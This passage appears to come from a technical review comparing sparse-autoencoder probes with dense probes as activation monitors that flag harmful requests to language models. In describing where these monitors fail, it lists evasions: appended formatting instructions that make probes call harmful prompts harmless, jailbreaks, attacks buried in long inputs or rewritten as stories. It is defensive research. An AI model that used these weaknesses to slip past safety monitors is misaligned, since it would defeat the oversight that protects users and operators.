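The losses are presumably also in AUROC. If so, the reconstruction probe's OOD score was about 0.951 with the original SAE and 0.960 with the fine-tuned one. Out of every thousand harmful–harmless pairs, the dense probe ranks about one in the wrong order, and the reconstruction probes rank about 49 and 40 in the wrong order. The reconstruction probes' scores are too low to guarantee that they catch any harmful messages at a 1% false-positive rate. The invented detector A, described earlier, had an AUROC of 0.95 and caught none at that rate.

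The loss was at most 0.0024 on familiar prompts, so an operator who tested only on those would not have noticed it. Fine-tuning closed about half of the overall gap but reduced the OOD loss by only about a fifth. This rough comparison suggests that fine-tuning helped mainly by gathering the concept into fewer features, and less by restoring lost information.

Smith and colleagues take the drop in OOD performance as a sign that SAEs discard information relevant to harmful intent. This is probably right, but part of the general signal could survive in the reconstruction without the probe using it. The reconstruction probe was almost perfect on its training data, so training did not push it towards a direction that would also work on new jailbreaks. Applying the original dense probe's weights to the reconstructed activations would show how much of its score came from the residual. Training another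 probe on reconstructions of the OOD prompts would show how much usable information remained.

### Four explanations

Smith and colleagues list four possible reasons why the sparse probes generalised badly, and guess that a mix of them is at work.

Harmful intent may not be a simple function of a few concepts. If so, a sparse probe would perform poorly even with a perfect SAE, while the dense probe may succeed by adding up weak evidence from many directions. Single-feature alarms in general would then have a problem that better SAE training could not fix. The researchers also consider a milder version, in which "harmful intent" is vague and depends on the labelers' values, but they note that the dense probe's success on new datasets would then be surprising.

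Alternatively, a few concepts might be enough, but the SAE may have learned them badly, as happens in feature absorption. Or the dictionary may lack some of the necessary directions, so that the probe has to approximate them with the features it has. In either case, better SAEs might close the gap.

The remaining explanation is that some patterns separate harmful from harmless prompts in the training data but not elsewhere. An SAE may represent these spurious patterns as well as it represents real signs of harm. If so, restricting a probe to a few features doesn't protect it from them, because the features it selects may be spurious.

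The reconstruction test is most informative about missing directions, since a dictionary without them would produce this kind of loss. It is much less informative about badly learned concepts, since absorption can leave the reconstruction perfect. Complexity cannot be the whole explanation, because a reconstruction probe can use every feature at once and would have lost nothing if the only problem were that harmful intent involves many concepts. Spurious patterns cannot be the whole explanation either, because the dense probe on raw activations could also use them and still generalised well.

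*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) gives more direct evidence of the spurious patterns. Fomin trained classifiers on 18 datasets of malicious and harmless prompts, leaving out one dataset at a time and testing on it. Among the 50 SAE features with the largest weights, 28% on Llama 3.1 8B and 44% on Gemma 3 27B depended on quirks of particular datasets: they lost at least half their weight, or changed sign, when some dataset was missing from the training data. Deleting these features did little to help the probe generalise. It changed the pooled AUROC on Llama by only 0.1 percentage points and raised accuracy on Gemma by only 0.7 points, which Fomin attributes to other features taking over their role.

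### Whether the experiment is a fair test of SAEs

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, disputed what the result shows about SAEs in an exchange with Neel Nanda, the study's senior author. Marks argued that even a perfect SAE, with a readable feature for everything in the activation, might not give sparse probes that generalise much better than dense ones. On this view, the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a small set of sensible concepts, which could be false however good the SAE was. Marks also saw no strong reason to have expected interpretability to help with this task.

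Nanda replied that SAEs should be useful for tasks people care about, such as detecting harmful intent. Nanda would have accepted a slightly worse score, but took a large gap to mean that SAEs had failed to find the right concepts, "whether because harmful intent isn't a true concept, or because our SAEs suck". Nanda added that this experiment was not the team's only reason for cutting back its basic SAE research. Other attempts to apply SAEs had also failed, and faults such as absorption and missing features had come to light. Team members disagreed about how much weight this one result deserved.

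Marks is right that a failed sparse probe does not show that the SAE is faulty. The study's reconstruction loss is better evidence of a fault, because that probe could use all the features. But even with a perfect SAE, a single-feature alarm will miss cases if harmful intent isn't one concept inside the model.

A commenter in the same discussion objected that the test starts with a human definition of harm and looks for it in the model, which favours the dense probe. The SAE might have learned a slightly different concept that the model uses, one that agrees with the human labels in, say, 98% of cases. Such a feature could be valuable for understanding the model and still perform worse than a probe trained on the labels. But an operator who wants to stop harmful requests needs the human definition, so the dense probe's advantage is real for that purpose.

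Marks proposed a different test, in which a person reads the features' labels and decides which ones the probe may use, whereas the DeepMind probes selected features purely by statistics. Marks and colleagues had earlier tried something similar to this proposal on a classifier that guesses people's professions from their biographies. They removed gender-related features, which the classifier had been using as a shortcut. Marks acknowledged that deleting gendered words from the text had since turned out to work well on that task too. In a later post, *principles for picking practical interpretability projects*, Marks argued that standard machine learning is the better choice for problems that are easy to detect from behaviour. Harmful requests seem to fit that description because people can label them by reading them, but hidden deception often does not.

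### How cleaning the data helped the dense probe

Smith and colleagues had already used the features' labels to clean their data. In an early version of the experiment, one of the features that best separated the two classes appeared to detect question marks. They then found that only Alpaca contained questions, while all the harmful examples were instructions. There were other formatting differences, such as prompts that ended in brackets. The researchers removed these differences before running the comparison.

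A dense probe trained on the original data would presumably have learned the same shortcuts and scored worse OOD, so the dense probe's near-perfect result is partly due to the SAE. The researchers doubt they would have noticed the question marks using only linear probes, unless they had read through the data by hand. But they point out that a parallel study of 113 classification tasks found similar flaws without an SAE, by examining the texts on which a linear probe scored highest.

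Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) show in *False Sense of Security* that dense probes can do badly when their training data is chosen less carefully. They trained classifiers on raw activations from seven models, with harmless prompts from Alpaca and harmful ones from one of two public collections. Accuracy was about 99% or higher on held-out prompts from the same sources, but fell to between 0% and 43% on HarmBench and AdvBench.

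To find out what these probes had learned, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite harmful prompts to ask for something innocent, such as how to make bread, while keeping their grammar and length. Probes trained on the original prompts still flagged at least 63% of the rewritten ones as harmful. When GPT-4o then paraphrased the innocent prompts, the probes correctly classified 83% to 100% of them as harmless. The probes had learned how harmful prompts are typically worded. The word-counting and list tasks in the DeepMind training data would have penalised some of this reliance on wording, because they include the wording of harmful requests in examples labelled harmless.

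### How far the ranking holds elsewhere

In Fomin's tests on unseen datasets, whether a dense probe or a probe on the whole SAE dictionary did better depended on the model. On Llama 3.1 8B, a dense linear probe had a pooled AUROC of 0.912, against 0.838 for the SAE probe. The dense probe was also 7.3 percentage points more accurate, but about five of those points came from a single large dataset of malicious instructions hidden in emails, code and tables. On Llama 3.3 70B, the best dense probe led by less than two points. On Gemma 3 27B, the SAE probe was more accurate, at 76.2% against 68.3%. But accuracy at a fixed threshold depends on how well the threshold suits the new data, so the SAE probe may not have ranked prompts better.

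Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, also found that SAE-based probes outperformed probes on raw activations when little computing power was available at inference. The DeepMind result is therefore good evidence about single features and small sets of features, but it does not show that dense probes beat every SAE-based probe.

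An OOD score of 0.999 is also not typical of dense probes. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) tested dense probes on unseen datasets. For Llama 3.1 8B, the AUROC on HarmBench was 81% when HarmBench was absent from training. It rose to 91% when they added a short instruction after the user's message, asking the model to classify it, and applied the probe at the end of that instruction. Instructions with the meaningless labels "A" and "B" improved average AUROC about as much as those with "malicious" and "benign", although the real labels helped recall at a 1% false-positive rate.

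The gap between a test set and a live service can be even larger. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), including some of the same DeepMind researchers, trained a linear probe to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained it on short prompts and conversations, averaged its score over all tokens, and set a threshold that falsely flagged about 1% of ordinary short prompts. The probe missed 14% of short attack prompts, 70% of prompts with jailbreaks and 99% of attacks buried in very long inputs.

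Averaging was a large part of the problem, because a harmful passage has little effect on the mean score of a text with hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens. When Kramár and colleagues took the highest value of a running average, the linear probe missed 3% of the jailbreaks and 2% of the long attacks, but it also flagged 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security. The probe they selected, which uses a small neural network and weights tokens by relevance, missed 2% of the jailbreaks and 3% of the long attacks and flagged 11% of those conversations. It still missed 42% of attacks that Gemini had rewritten as stories.

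## Sparse and dense probes on 113 classification tasks

Harmful intent could be unusually hard for an SAE to capture, because it is a broad concept and people disagree about its boundaries. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) compared SAE probes with probes on raw activations across 113 tasks, most of them unrelated to safety. The SAE probes again did worse on average, so the DeepMind result is not specific to harmful intent. The two studies aren't fully independent, because Neel Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan worked on both, but the second covers a far wider range of concepts.

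### How the comparison worked

Each task is a yes-or-no question about a text of up to 1,024 tokens, such as whether a headline ran on the front page, whether a name belongs to a basketball player, or whether one sentence follows from another. A few are closer to what a safety monitor looks for, including toxic chat messages and hate speech. The researchers recorded Gemma 2 9B's activation at the last token of each text and passed it through a Gemma Scope SAE. They then compared each feature's average activity on the positive training texts, $T_1$, and the negative ones, $T_0$:

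$$\Delta_i = \left| \frac{1}{|T_1|}\sum_{h \in T_1} f_i(h) - \frac{1}{|T_0|}\sum_{h \in T_0} f_i(h) \right|$$

They kept the $k$ features with the largest differences, usually 16 or 128, and trained a linear classifier on them.

*SAEBench* (2025), a suite of tests for SAEs, uses the same selection rule because earlier work had found it about as good as more complex ones. But the rule could easily miss a feature for a rare kind of harm. A feature that fires at strength 10 on 2% of the positive texts, and never on negative ones, has a difference in means of only 0.2. A feature that averages 20 on positive texts and 19 on negative ones has a difference of 1 and ranks higher, even if it barely separates the two classes.

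The SAE probes were compared with five methods trained on the raw activations. One was logistic regression, a dense linear probe, and another applied the same regression after reducing the activations to their main directions of variation. The other three can draw curved boundaries: a nearest-neighbour classifier, gradient-boosted decision trees (a series of small trees, each correcting the errors of those before it) and small neural networks. Logistic regression most often had the best test score, so for most of these concepts the nonlinear methods did not help.

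An operator has to choose a method before seeing how it performs on new data. Kantamneni and colleagues simulated this choice in a test they call the "quiver of arrows". For each task, they picked the baseline with the highest AUROC on validation data and recorded its AUROC on separate test data. They then added SAE probes to the options, chose again by validation AUROC and measured the change in test AUROC. An SAE probe could therefore affect the result only if it had the highest validation AUROC.

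In a forum post about the paper, Subhash Kantamneni and Josh Engels describe a mistake that this procedure prevents. SAE probes at first seemed to perform better on some very noisy datasets, but the researchers had been taking the best test score among several methods. When they chose the method by validation score instead, they could no longer reliably pick the better one.

### Plentiful, scarce and mislabelled data

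With balanced classes and up to 1,024 training examples, an SAE probe had the best validation score on 14 of the 113 tasks. Adding SAE probes to the toolkit slightly lowered the average test score. This can happen because each extra method adds a chance of selecting a worse probe that scored well on validation by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that adding several SAE probes at once may have put those probes at a disadvantage, but the best SAE probe also did worse than the baseline in a direct comparison.

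The researchers had not expected SAE probes to win under these conditions, since an SAE loses some information and a dense probe has enough data to find a good direction. They hoped sparse features would help when a dense probe is more likely to go wrong, so they cut the training data to as few as two examples, varied the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%, and flipped up to half of the labels at random. SAE probes brought no gain on average under any of these conditions. The validation rule still selected them on up to 40 tasks, partly because several methods often tied with perfect validation scores on tiny datasets, and the researchers broke ties in the SAE probe's favour. Results on Llama 3.1 8B were the same overall, though SAE probes did better on a few tasks.

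A dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences provided some evidence for single features. One feature seemed to fire on ungrammatical text, and many of the sentences it fired on that were labelled grammatical were actually ungrammatical. Three language models, voting on 1,000 sentences, disagreed with 25% of the labels. On the mislabelled sentences, this single feature was more accurate than a 128-feature probe, which was much more accurate than logistic regression. All three classifiers had about the same accuracy on the whole corrected dataset, so the single feature must have done worse than the others on the correctly labelled sentences.

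A probe on a single feature has only a threshold to fit, so it can't learn the labellers' mistakes as a dense probe can. This could help in detecting harm, where labels are often disputable. But sparse probes had no advantage when the researchers flipped labels at random. Perhaps random errors largely cancel out in training, whereas consistent mistakes by human labellers form a pattern that a dense probe can learn.

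### Why a "living room" feature failed in French

Kantamneni and colleagues built or borrowed shifted versions of eight tasks. Some had harder examples of the same grammar or logic problem, some were in another language, and others altered the spelling of names or replaced historical figures with cartoon characters. Logistic regression generally transferred better than the SAE probe.

The researchers tested whether irrelevant features caused the poor transfer on three tasks where the SAE probe had done badly on shifted data. One language model described the eight features selected for each task, and another ranked them by relevance. The researchers then removed the lowest-ranked features. Keeping only the top-ranked feature instead of all eight raised the AUROC on shifted data by 0.024 for one task and 0.052 for another. Pruning did not help on the third task, recognising politicians among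 historical figures, and the researchers concluded that this task needed all eight features.

Those gains were small compared with what the probes had lost. In detecting the phrase "living room", the top feature had an AUROC of 0.99 on English text and 0.64 on French. When the researchers translated the phrase into 15 languages, the feature was most active on the English version and did not activate at all on the French one. Its label mentions living rooms and parlours but not English. A monitor for a dangerous substance could miss a request in French in the same way if its feature responded to the English name but not the French one.

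The descriptions also did not reliably predict which features would transfer. For the living-room task, the ranking model put a feature about laboratory equipment last of the eight, but that feature had the highest AUROC on the French data, at 0.65.

### What the best single feature represents

For each task, the researchers also found the single feature that worked best and had a language model label it. The results below are for test data of the same kind as the training data.

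| Task | Automatic label of the best single feature | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Text contains "living room" | Rooms in a house, especially living rooms | 0.999 |
| Place is in Italy | Names of researchers and scientific authors | 0.989 |
| News topic (three tasks) | Mathematical or programming notation | 0.988–0.991 |
| Fake news | Conspiracy theories and secretive organisations | 0.968 |
| Spam | Text messaging | 0.907 |
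| Headline from Obama's presidency | Strings of numbers | 0.782 |

The Italy feature responds to Italian things but is mislabeled, so someone searching the labels for "Italy" would miss it. The feature for news topics is a worse problem. Kantamneni and colleagues think it tracked text length, which happened to differ between the classes. A single feature can therefore score almost perfectly on a test without representing the concept.

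Single features also do not typically score this high. When the researchers increased $k$ from 1 to 512, scores rose on almost every task. On a few tasks, the score jumped at some value of $k$, as expected if the probe had just gained an important missing feature. On most, it rose smoothly, which suggests that the useful evidence was spread over many features, although some features added later may have picked up quirks of the dataset.

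### Accuracy with 1, 20 and 100 features

Delisle and Tan (2026) measured this rise in more detail in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained small SAEs on eight models and tested them on four classification tasks: film review sentiment, product review sentiment, news topic, and emotion. They selected features by how much information each one's firing gave about the class, and averaged each feature's activity over up to 64 tokens. The dense probe used the raw activations, averaged the same way.

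| Model | 20 random features | 1 feature | 20 features | 100 features | Dense linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 47.8% | 59.1% | 75.1% | 79.0% | 80.0% |
| Pythia 160M | 48.0% | 55.6% | 73.7% | 77.8% | 79.2% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 46.8% | 56.4% | 78.8% | 82.6% | 83.9% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 45.7% | 59.7% | 79.0% | 83.0% | 86.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45.5% | 58.2% | 79.4% | 83.3% | 86.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 46.7% | 58.2% | 78.9% | 82.0% | 86.2% |
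| Gemma 2 2B | 48.3% | 59.2% | 80.5% | 83.9% | 86.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 47.1% | 62.7% | 79.8% | 83.9% | 86.4% |

Twenty features closed 72% to 81% of the gap between one feature and the dense probe, and a hundred closed 85% to 95%. The remaining gap was 1.0 to 4.2 percentage points and was larger on the bigger models in the table than on GPT-2. These figures are based on accuracy averaged over the four tasks, not recall at a low false-positive rate.

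The figures for one feature probably make single-feature alarms look worse than they are. The news and emotion tasks have more than two classes, which are hard to separate with one number, while an alarm only has to separate harmful texts from the rest. The SAEs were also small, with four times as many features as the activation has entries, and Delisle and Tan trained them on only five million tokens. Even so, the steady rise fits what Kantamneni and colleagues found with much larger SAEs.

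### Single features that recognise unanswerable questions

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) tested single features on a more abstract concept, whether a question can be answered. They gave the chat version of Gemma 2 a passage and a question, then used the last token's activation to predict whether the passage contained the answer. They used 2,000 examples from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, to find the best features and train a dense linear probe. On other SQuAD examples, the best features were right about 80% of the time and the dense probe about 90%.

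They then tried the features and the dense probe on four other kinds of question. One set resembled SQuAD, another had yes-or-no questions, and a third had equations that sometimes included an undefined variable. The fourth asked for the age of either a celebrity or a person with an invented name. A few of the top features matched the dense probe on the SQuAD-like questions, but the features did badly on the yes-or-no questions. Some features did well on the celebrity questions, where the dense probe did badly. The dense probe's results varied a lot with the sample of training examples.

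Heindrich and colleagues searched each dataset separately and found, for each, a feature with over 80% accuracy. The SAE therefore had useful features for each kind of question, but a search on SQuAD often failed to find them. This is a problem for an operator who uses known attacks to choose an alarm feature, because the SAE may contain a feature for the next kind of attack that the alarm doesn't use.

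Combining up to five features improved accuracy on SQuAD but did not beat the best single feature on the other datasets. All five came from the same search on SQuAD, so they may well have missed the same cases. An operator who wants several features to cover new cases probably needs to choose them using more varied examples.

### How a stronger baseline removed much of the advantage

The comparisons by Kantamneni and colleagues had so far used only the last token. Anthropic researchers had earlier reported a slight advantage for SAE probes that used max-pooling over the whole text. To test whether pooling explained the different results, Kantamneni and colleagues max-pooled 128 features and compared the resulting probe with the last-token baselines. The share of tasks on which SAE probes outperformed the baselines rose from 2.2% to 19.6%.

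But only the SAE probe had access to the whole text in this comparison. The researchers therefore trained a dense probe that also used every token, with two learned vectors, $q$ and $v$. If $h_t$ is the activation at token $t$, its score is

$$\sum_t a_t\,(v \cdot h_t), \qquad a_t = \frac{e^{q\cdot h_t}}{\sum_s e^{q\cdot h_s}}$$

The vector $v$ measures the concept at each token, while $q$ determines how much each token counts. The weights $a_t$ add up to 1, so the probe can put most of the weight on a few relevant words. When the researchers used validation scores to choose between last-token and whole-text methods for both the SAE and dense probes, the SAE probes' share of wins fell to 8.7%.

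These percentages correspond to only one, nine and four wins out of the 46 tasks in the paper's results table, although the paper gives the sample as 60 tasks. They are good evidence that a weak baseline can create an apparent SAE advantage, but a poor estimate of how often SAE probes would win elsewhere. The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) warns against using this one comparison to explain every disagreement in the literature, because other studies differ in how they select features and which classifiers they use.

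### Detecting known concepts and discovering unknown ones

All of these tasks start with a known concept, and Peng and colleagues consider SAEs less effective for that kind of use. SAEs have done better when the task is to discover the concept. In one study that Peng and colleagues cite, researchers investigating what makes people click on headlines selected SAE features that predicted clicks and had a language model describe them. This produced better hypotheses than methods without an SAE.

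A feature that misses half the examples of its concept can still suggest a good hypothesis, because researchers can then label texts for that concept directly and test the hypothesis without the feature. A monitor that uses the feature as an alarm has no such second step, so it misses the same examples.

Peng and colleagues attribute the poor detection results to the information an SAE loses. But a representation with less information can still be easier to learn from when examples are scarce, which is what Kantamneni and colleagues had hoped to find.

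Synthetic data offers better evidence that the SAEs themselves are at fault. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) built activations from known features, which rules out a mismatch between human labels and the model's concepts. Dense linear probes had an average F1 score of 0.974, against about 0.88 for the best SAE design. Newer designs have not clearly solved the problem on real models. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight of them and found a slight upward trend that was not statistically significant. A real improvement might be hard to detect with such tests, because *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) found that it was hard to separate variants of one design even with the most reliable of the SAE metrics examined.

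Peng and colleagues accept that SAEs may yet prove useful for known concepts, especially when cost matters, and that some researchers consider problems involving known concepts the most important. But discovering unknown concepts and detecting known ones can work together. Peng and colleagues describe a project in which SAE features helped researchers discover that human raters had often preferred toxic answers in data used to train models. Once researchers know about such a problem, they can collect examples of it and train a dense probe.

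### From ordinary tasks to rare harms

The results on the 113 tasks are strong evidence of a general weakness in SAE probes, but we can infer little from them about how many harmful messages an alarm would catch. Kantamneni and colleagues measured AUROC, and some of their test sets had only about 100 examples. If half of those are negative, a single false alarm already makes the false-positive rate 2%. Also, none of the shifted datasets came from someone trying to evade the detector.

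The tasks probably make SAEs look better than they would on rare harms, because most of them concern common topics such as sports, cities and news. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on synthetic activations in which some features occurred far more often than others. Recovery of the true features fell sharply as the frequencies became more uneven and the number of features grew. Even when all features occurred equally often, the average similarity between learned and true directions for one common SAE design fell from 0.98 with about 3,000 features to 0.18 with about 12,000. Choi and colleagues caution that nobody knows which of these settings is closest to a real model. If real concepts are both numerous and very uneven in frequency, features for rare harms will be less reliable than features for common topics.

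Kantamneni and colleagues also never let positive examples fall below 5% of the data, whereas a laboratory may have thousands of ordinary transcripts and only a few in which its model misbehaved. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained several kinds of dense and SAE probes on one to ten positive examples, with either an equal number of negative examples or all the negatives available (1,750 for detecting spam emails and 340 for detecting dishonest answers). For the five best probes, the extra negatives raised average recall at a 1% false-positive rate by 9 percentage points on spam emails and 3 points on dishonesty. On spam text messages, which were absent from the training data, the extra negatives lowered recall by 3 points.

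## Many features pooled over a text: bioweapon requests and harassment

Kantamneni and colleagues made most of their comparisons at the last token of a text. But the evidence of harm may be elsewhere, for example when a message names a dangerous substance in its first sentence and reveals its purpose much later. In two studies, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI trained probes on many SAE features, using every token of the text. The Anthropic team tested its probes on requests related to bioweapons, and the OpenAI team tested its probes on harassment and violence. Both teams found that these probes could outperform probes on raw activations.

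### How max-pooling works

A text of $T$ tokens has $T$ activations, $h_1$ to $h_T$, and the SAE turns each of them into a list of feature activities. Max-pooling keeps each feature's highest activity anywhere in the text:

$$m_i = \max_{t} f_i(h_t)$$

The probe is then a linear classifier on the pooled list, with the score $b + \sum_i w_i m_i$. The list has one number per feature, however long the text is.

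Suppose a request names a pathogen early on and, much later, asks how to spread it. A pathogen feature reaches 5 at the name, a spreading feature reaches 4 at the question, and both are zero everywhere else. A probe that uses these features only at the last token gets two zeros. A detector that adds the two features at each token and takes the highest total gets 5, the same score it gives a news article that only mentions the pathogen. Pooling each feature over the whole text before adding gives 9 for the request and 5 for the article.

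The concept in this example is spread over features, because no single feature fires on all of its cases, and over tokens, because the evidence lies at different places in the text. Max-pooling handles only the spread over tokens, and the weighted sum that follows handles the spread over features. A single-feature alarm that takes its feature's highest activity in a text already uses max-pooling, but it still misses every text on which that feature never fires.

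Pooling also discards where in the text each feature fired, so a message that mentions a pathogen in one sentence and asks how to spread fertiliser in another could score 9 as well.

The language model may already combine some of the information spread across a text, because each token's activation depends on the tokens before it. Smith and colleagues gave this explanation for their small gain from pooling.

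### Why raw activations pool badly

A sparse feature's activity is zero when the feature is absent and rises as it gets stronger, so its maximum over a text measures how strongly the feature appeared at its peak. A single entry of the raw activation vector usually has no such meaning, because a concept's direction mixes many entries. Taking the maximum of each entry separately combines values from different tokens, which can erase the concept.

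Suppose each token's activation has two entries, and harm is the first entry minus the second. A harmless text has activations (3, 3) and (1, 1) at its two tokens, so the difference is 0 at both. A harmful text has (3, 3) and (3, 1), so the difference is 2 at the second token. Max-pooling turns both texts into (3, 3), so no classifier can tell them apart from the pooled activations. A feature that measures the difference at each token has a maximum of 0 over the harmless text and 2 over the harmful one.

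The directions can be learned without an SAE. For MultiMax, one of their designs for Gemini, Kramár and colleagues learned several directions from labelled prompts, took the highest value of each over the text and added up these values. Setting weak readings to zero, as an SAE does, also seems to matter little. When Tillman and Mossing pooled each feature's reading before that step in the OpenAI study, the probe performed about as well.

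They also found that max-pooling made probes on raw activations worse, as the two-entry example suggests. But the Anthropic researchers reported that it improved such probes on their synthetic prompts. Real activations have thousands of entries, so part of the signal can survive max-pooling even if each entry is a poor measure of the concept.

### Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers

Bricken, Marcus and colleagues at Anthropic introduced max-pooling for SAE probes in October 2024 in *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*. They trained classifiers on synthetic prompts to separate harmful from harmless prompts related to bioweapons, then tested them on several other synthetic sets and one set written by people. They asked readers to treat the results like preliminary experiments that a colleague might share at a lab meeting.

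The feature probe could use every feature in the dictionary, but a penalty pushed most of its weights to zero. The researchers compared it with a dense linear probe, first on a small 18-layer model and then on Claude 3 Sonnet with a million-feature SAE. They added biology text to the SAEs' training data so that the dictionaries would represent biology in more detail.

On the synthetic prompts, max-pooled features did about as well as raw activations or slightly better. On the human-written prompts, the dense probe was slightly ahead on Claude 3 Sonnet, and last-token probes beat pooled ones on the small model. Bricken and colleagues weren't sure why, but they suggest that pooling may have led the probe to overfit, because it gives the probe about a hundred times as many active features per prompt and so more ways to fit quirks of synthetic text. Features had no advantage on the human-written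 set, which is probably the better guide to a real service.

The SAE probe's biggest advantage over the dense probe was on prompts translated into languages such as Korean and Hebrew or encoded in formats such as base64, where its AUROC was 0.96 against 0.90. The dense probe also classified a question about the long-term effects of pneumonia differently when it was written in text-message spelling, whereas the SAE probe classified both versions as harmless.

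These gains depended on the training data. If a language model was trained on conversations with markers for the human and the assistant, the texts used for the SAE and the classifier need the same markers. Adding them improved the SAE probe, and extra biology text improved it further on every set except the human-written one. An operator who wants similar results for several kinds of harm may therefore need to train SAEs on extra data for each, which weakens the appeal of using one SAE for everything.

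### What the residual added

Bricken and colleagues also tested whether the SAE residual could explain why features sometimes did worse. They trained a separate classifier on the residual and gave its predicted probability to the SAE probe as an extra input. This closed the gap with the dense probe on Claude 3 Sonnet when using last-token activations.

The classifier on the residual alone performed about as well as the one on features or on raw activations, which is odd if the residual holds only what the features lack. The researchers hypothesize that the penalty on activity makes each feature fire too weakly, so part of every active feature's contribution stays in the residual. If so, the result may not mean that the SAE missed part of the concept.

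The effect is easy to calculate for one active feature with a direction $d$ of length 1. Suppose the activation is $a\,d$ and the SAE reports an activity of $f$. The training objective is then

$$(a - f)^2 + \lambda f$$

which is smallest at $f = a - \lambda/2$ (if $a$ is larger than $\lambda/2$). The residual is therefore $\frac{\lambda}{2}\,d$, however strong the feature was. It records which feature fired but not how strongly, and a linear classifier can simply use large weights to read it.

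If this explanation is right, a good score on the residual doesn't show that the dictionary lacks the concept. Smith and colleagues trained a probe on the SAE's reconstruction, which measures lost information better because a probe can correct for features that are merely too weak. Bricken and colleagues did not investigate further.

### Small decision trees

A weighted sum over hundreds of features is hard to review, so the Anthropic team also trained decision trees, which classify a prompt using a short series of yes-or-no questions. Their best trees used up to five questions per prompt. These trees did worse than the linear probes, though trees trained on features did better than trees trained on raw activations.

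A simplified two-level decision tree uses three features. One fires on mentions of dangerous pathogens, and the other two fire on practical steps in making a pathogen usable as a weapon. The thresholds are all close to zero, so the tree mostly checks whether a feature fires at all. Each prompt goes through two of the three checks. A reviewer can follow the whole decision, which is harder with a single alarm feature whose label may be too broad.

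An alarm based only on the pathogen feature would flag every student who mentions a pathogen, and the second check prevents some of these false alarms. Bricken and colleagues recommend this kind of decision tree only where ease of understanding matters more than performance.

### A formatting shortcut in the training data

Readable features also revealed a flaw in the synthetic prompts. One feature with a large negative weight, which counted as evidence of harmlessness, fired on instructions for formatting the answer. It was active in 10–15% of the prompts in three of the synthetic sets, and most of those prompts were harmless. The probe had learned a real pattern in its training data that was unrelated to biology.

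To test how much this shortcut mattered, the researchers added formatting instructions to 300 harmful prompts, in three versions each. Both the SAE probe and the dense probe then classified almost all of the 900 altered prompts as harmless. The researchers also looked for a similar weakness by examining the most heavily weighted entries of the raw activation, but the additions they found this way had much less effect on either probe. Both probes therefore relied on the shortcut, but it was easy to find only by looking at the features. An attacker with access to the features could find it the same way.

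Removing the formatting feature and retraining lowered performance on most of the synthetic sets but made no difference on the human-written one. This casts some doubt on the result for translated prompts, because the translated set was one of the three in which the feature often fired. Part of the SAE probe's 0.96 on that set may come from detecting formatting instructions in other languages.

Text added at the end of a prompt can raise a feature's maximum activation but never lower it, because a token's activation doesn't depend on the tokens after it. The added text can therefore lower a pooled probe's score only by activating features with negative weights. A pooled SAE probe with no negative weights would be immune to added endings, though not to rewording, but it couldn't use evidence that a text is innocent, such as signs of fiction. Bricken and colleagues did not test this design.

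### Harassment and violence in ChatGPT-4o

Tillman and Mossing tested pooled probes on real moderation data in April 2025. They used an earlier version of ChatGPT-4o and an SAE with 512,000 features, about 64 of them active per token. They trained the SAE on general text and then on chat conversations, adding no task-related data. Experts labelled 2,610 passages for categories of restricted content, including harassment and violence. The test set was a fifth of these passages and included 149 examples of harassment and 222 of violence. The researchers also tried to detect false answers to factual questions and the sentiment of film reviews.

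After max-pooling, they ranked the features by how much their averages differed between the two classes and trained a linear probe on the highest-ranked ones. About 1,000 features worked best regardless of the amount of training data, although the exact number made little difference. With the most training data, ten features were enough for competitive results on harassment.

Ten features is a tiny share of 512,000, so harassment may be spread across far fewer features than the general results on sparse probes suggest. But finding those ten took many labeled examples, including about 600 of harassment if the training set had the same share of it as the test set. Tillman and Mossing do not report how the best single feature performed, so we can't tell from their results how much harassment an alarm on that feature would have missed.

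The pooled SAE probe generally outperformed a dense linear probe on the last token, except on film reviews, where it did worse when there were few training examples. An SAE probe on the last token did better there than the pooled one, which suggests that pooling, not the SAE, caused the poorer result. The researchers think the model had already combined the information about sentiment by the last token, so including the other tokens mostly added noise.

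This comparison gives the SAE probe more text than the raw-activation probe. Tillman and Mossing tried to correct for this by max-pooling or averaging the raw activations over all tokens, but both did worse than using the last token alone. They didn't try a dense probe that learns which tokens matter, although probes of that kind matched pooled SAE probes on many of the 113 tasks. *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (2025) also reports that pooled features outperformed raw activations on safety-related tasks, but its baseline again used only the last token.

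A fair test of pooling would hold the model, layer, data and tuning effort fixed and vary the pooling, the choice of features and the type of classifier, as the survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* recommends. Neither laboratory did this. Tillman and Mossing also report anecdotally that a much smaller model fine-tuned for moderation matched or slightly beat their best probes on harassment and violence, but it was trained on a different and larger dataset.

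### Asking the model before probing

Tillman and Mossing's other method, prompted probing, needs no SAE. They gave the model the passage followed by a question, such as whether the passage contains violence, and trained a dense linear probe on the last token of the prompt. The question is meant to make the model gather the relevant information from the whole passage at that token.

Prompted probing did best when labelled examples were scarce and about as well as the pooled SAE probe when they were plentiful. Combining the two brought no substantial gain. On harassment, the pooled SAE probe alone roughly matched the best combination. These results would be expected if both methods recover the same information, with prompted probing using a prompt to make the model gather it and the pooled probe taking each feature's maximum over the text.

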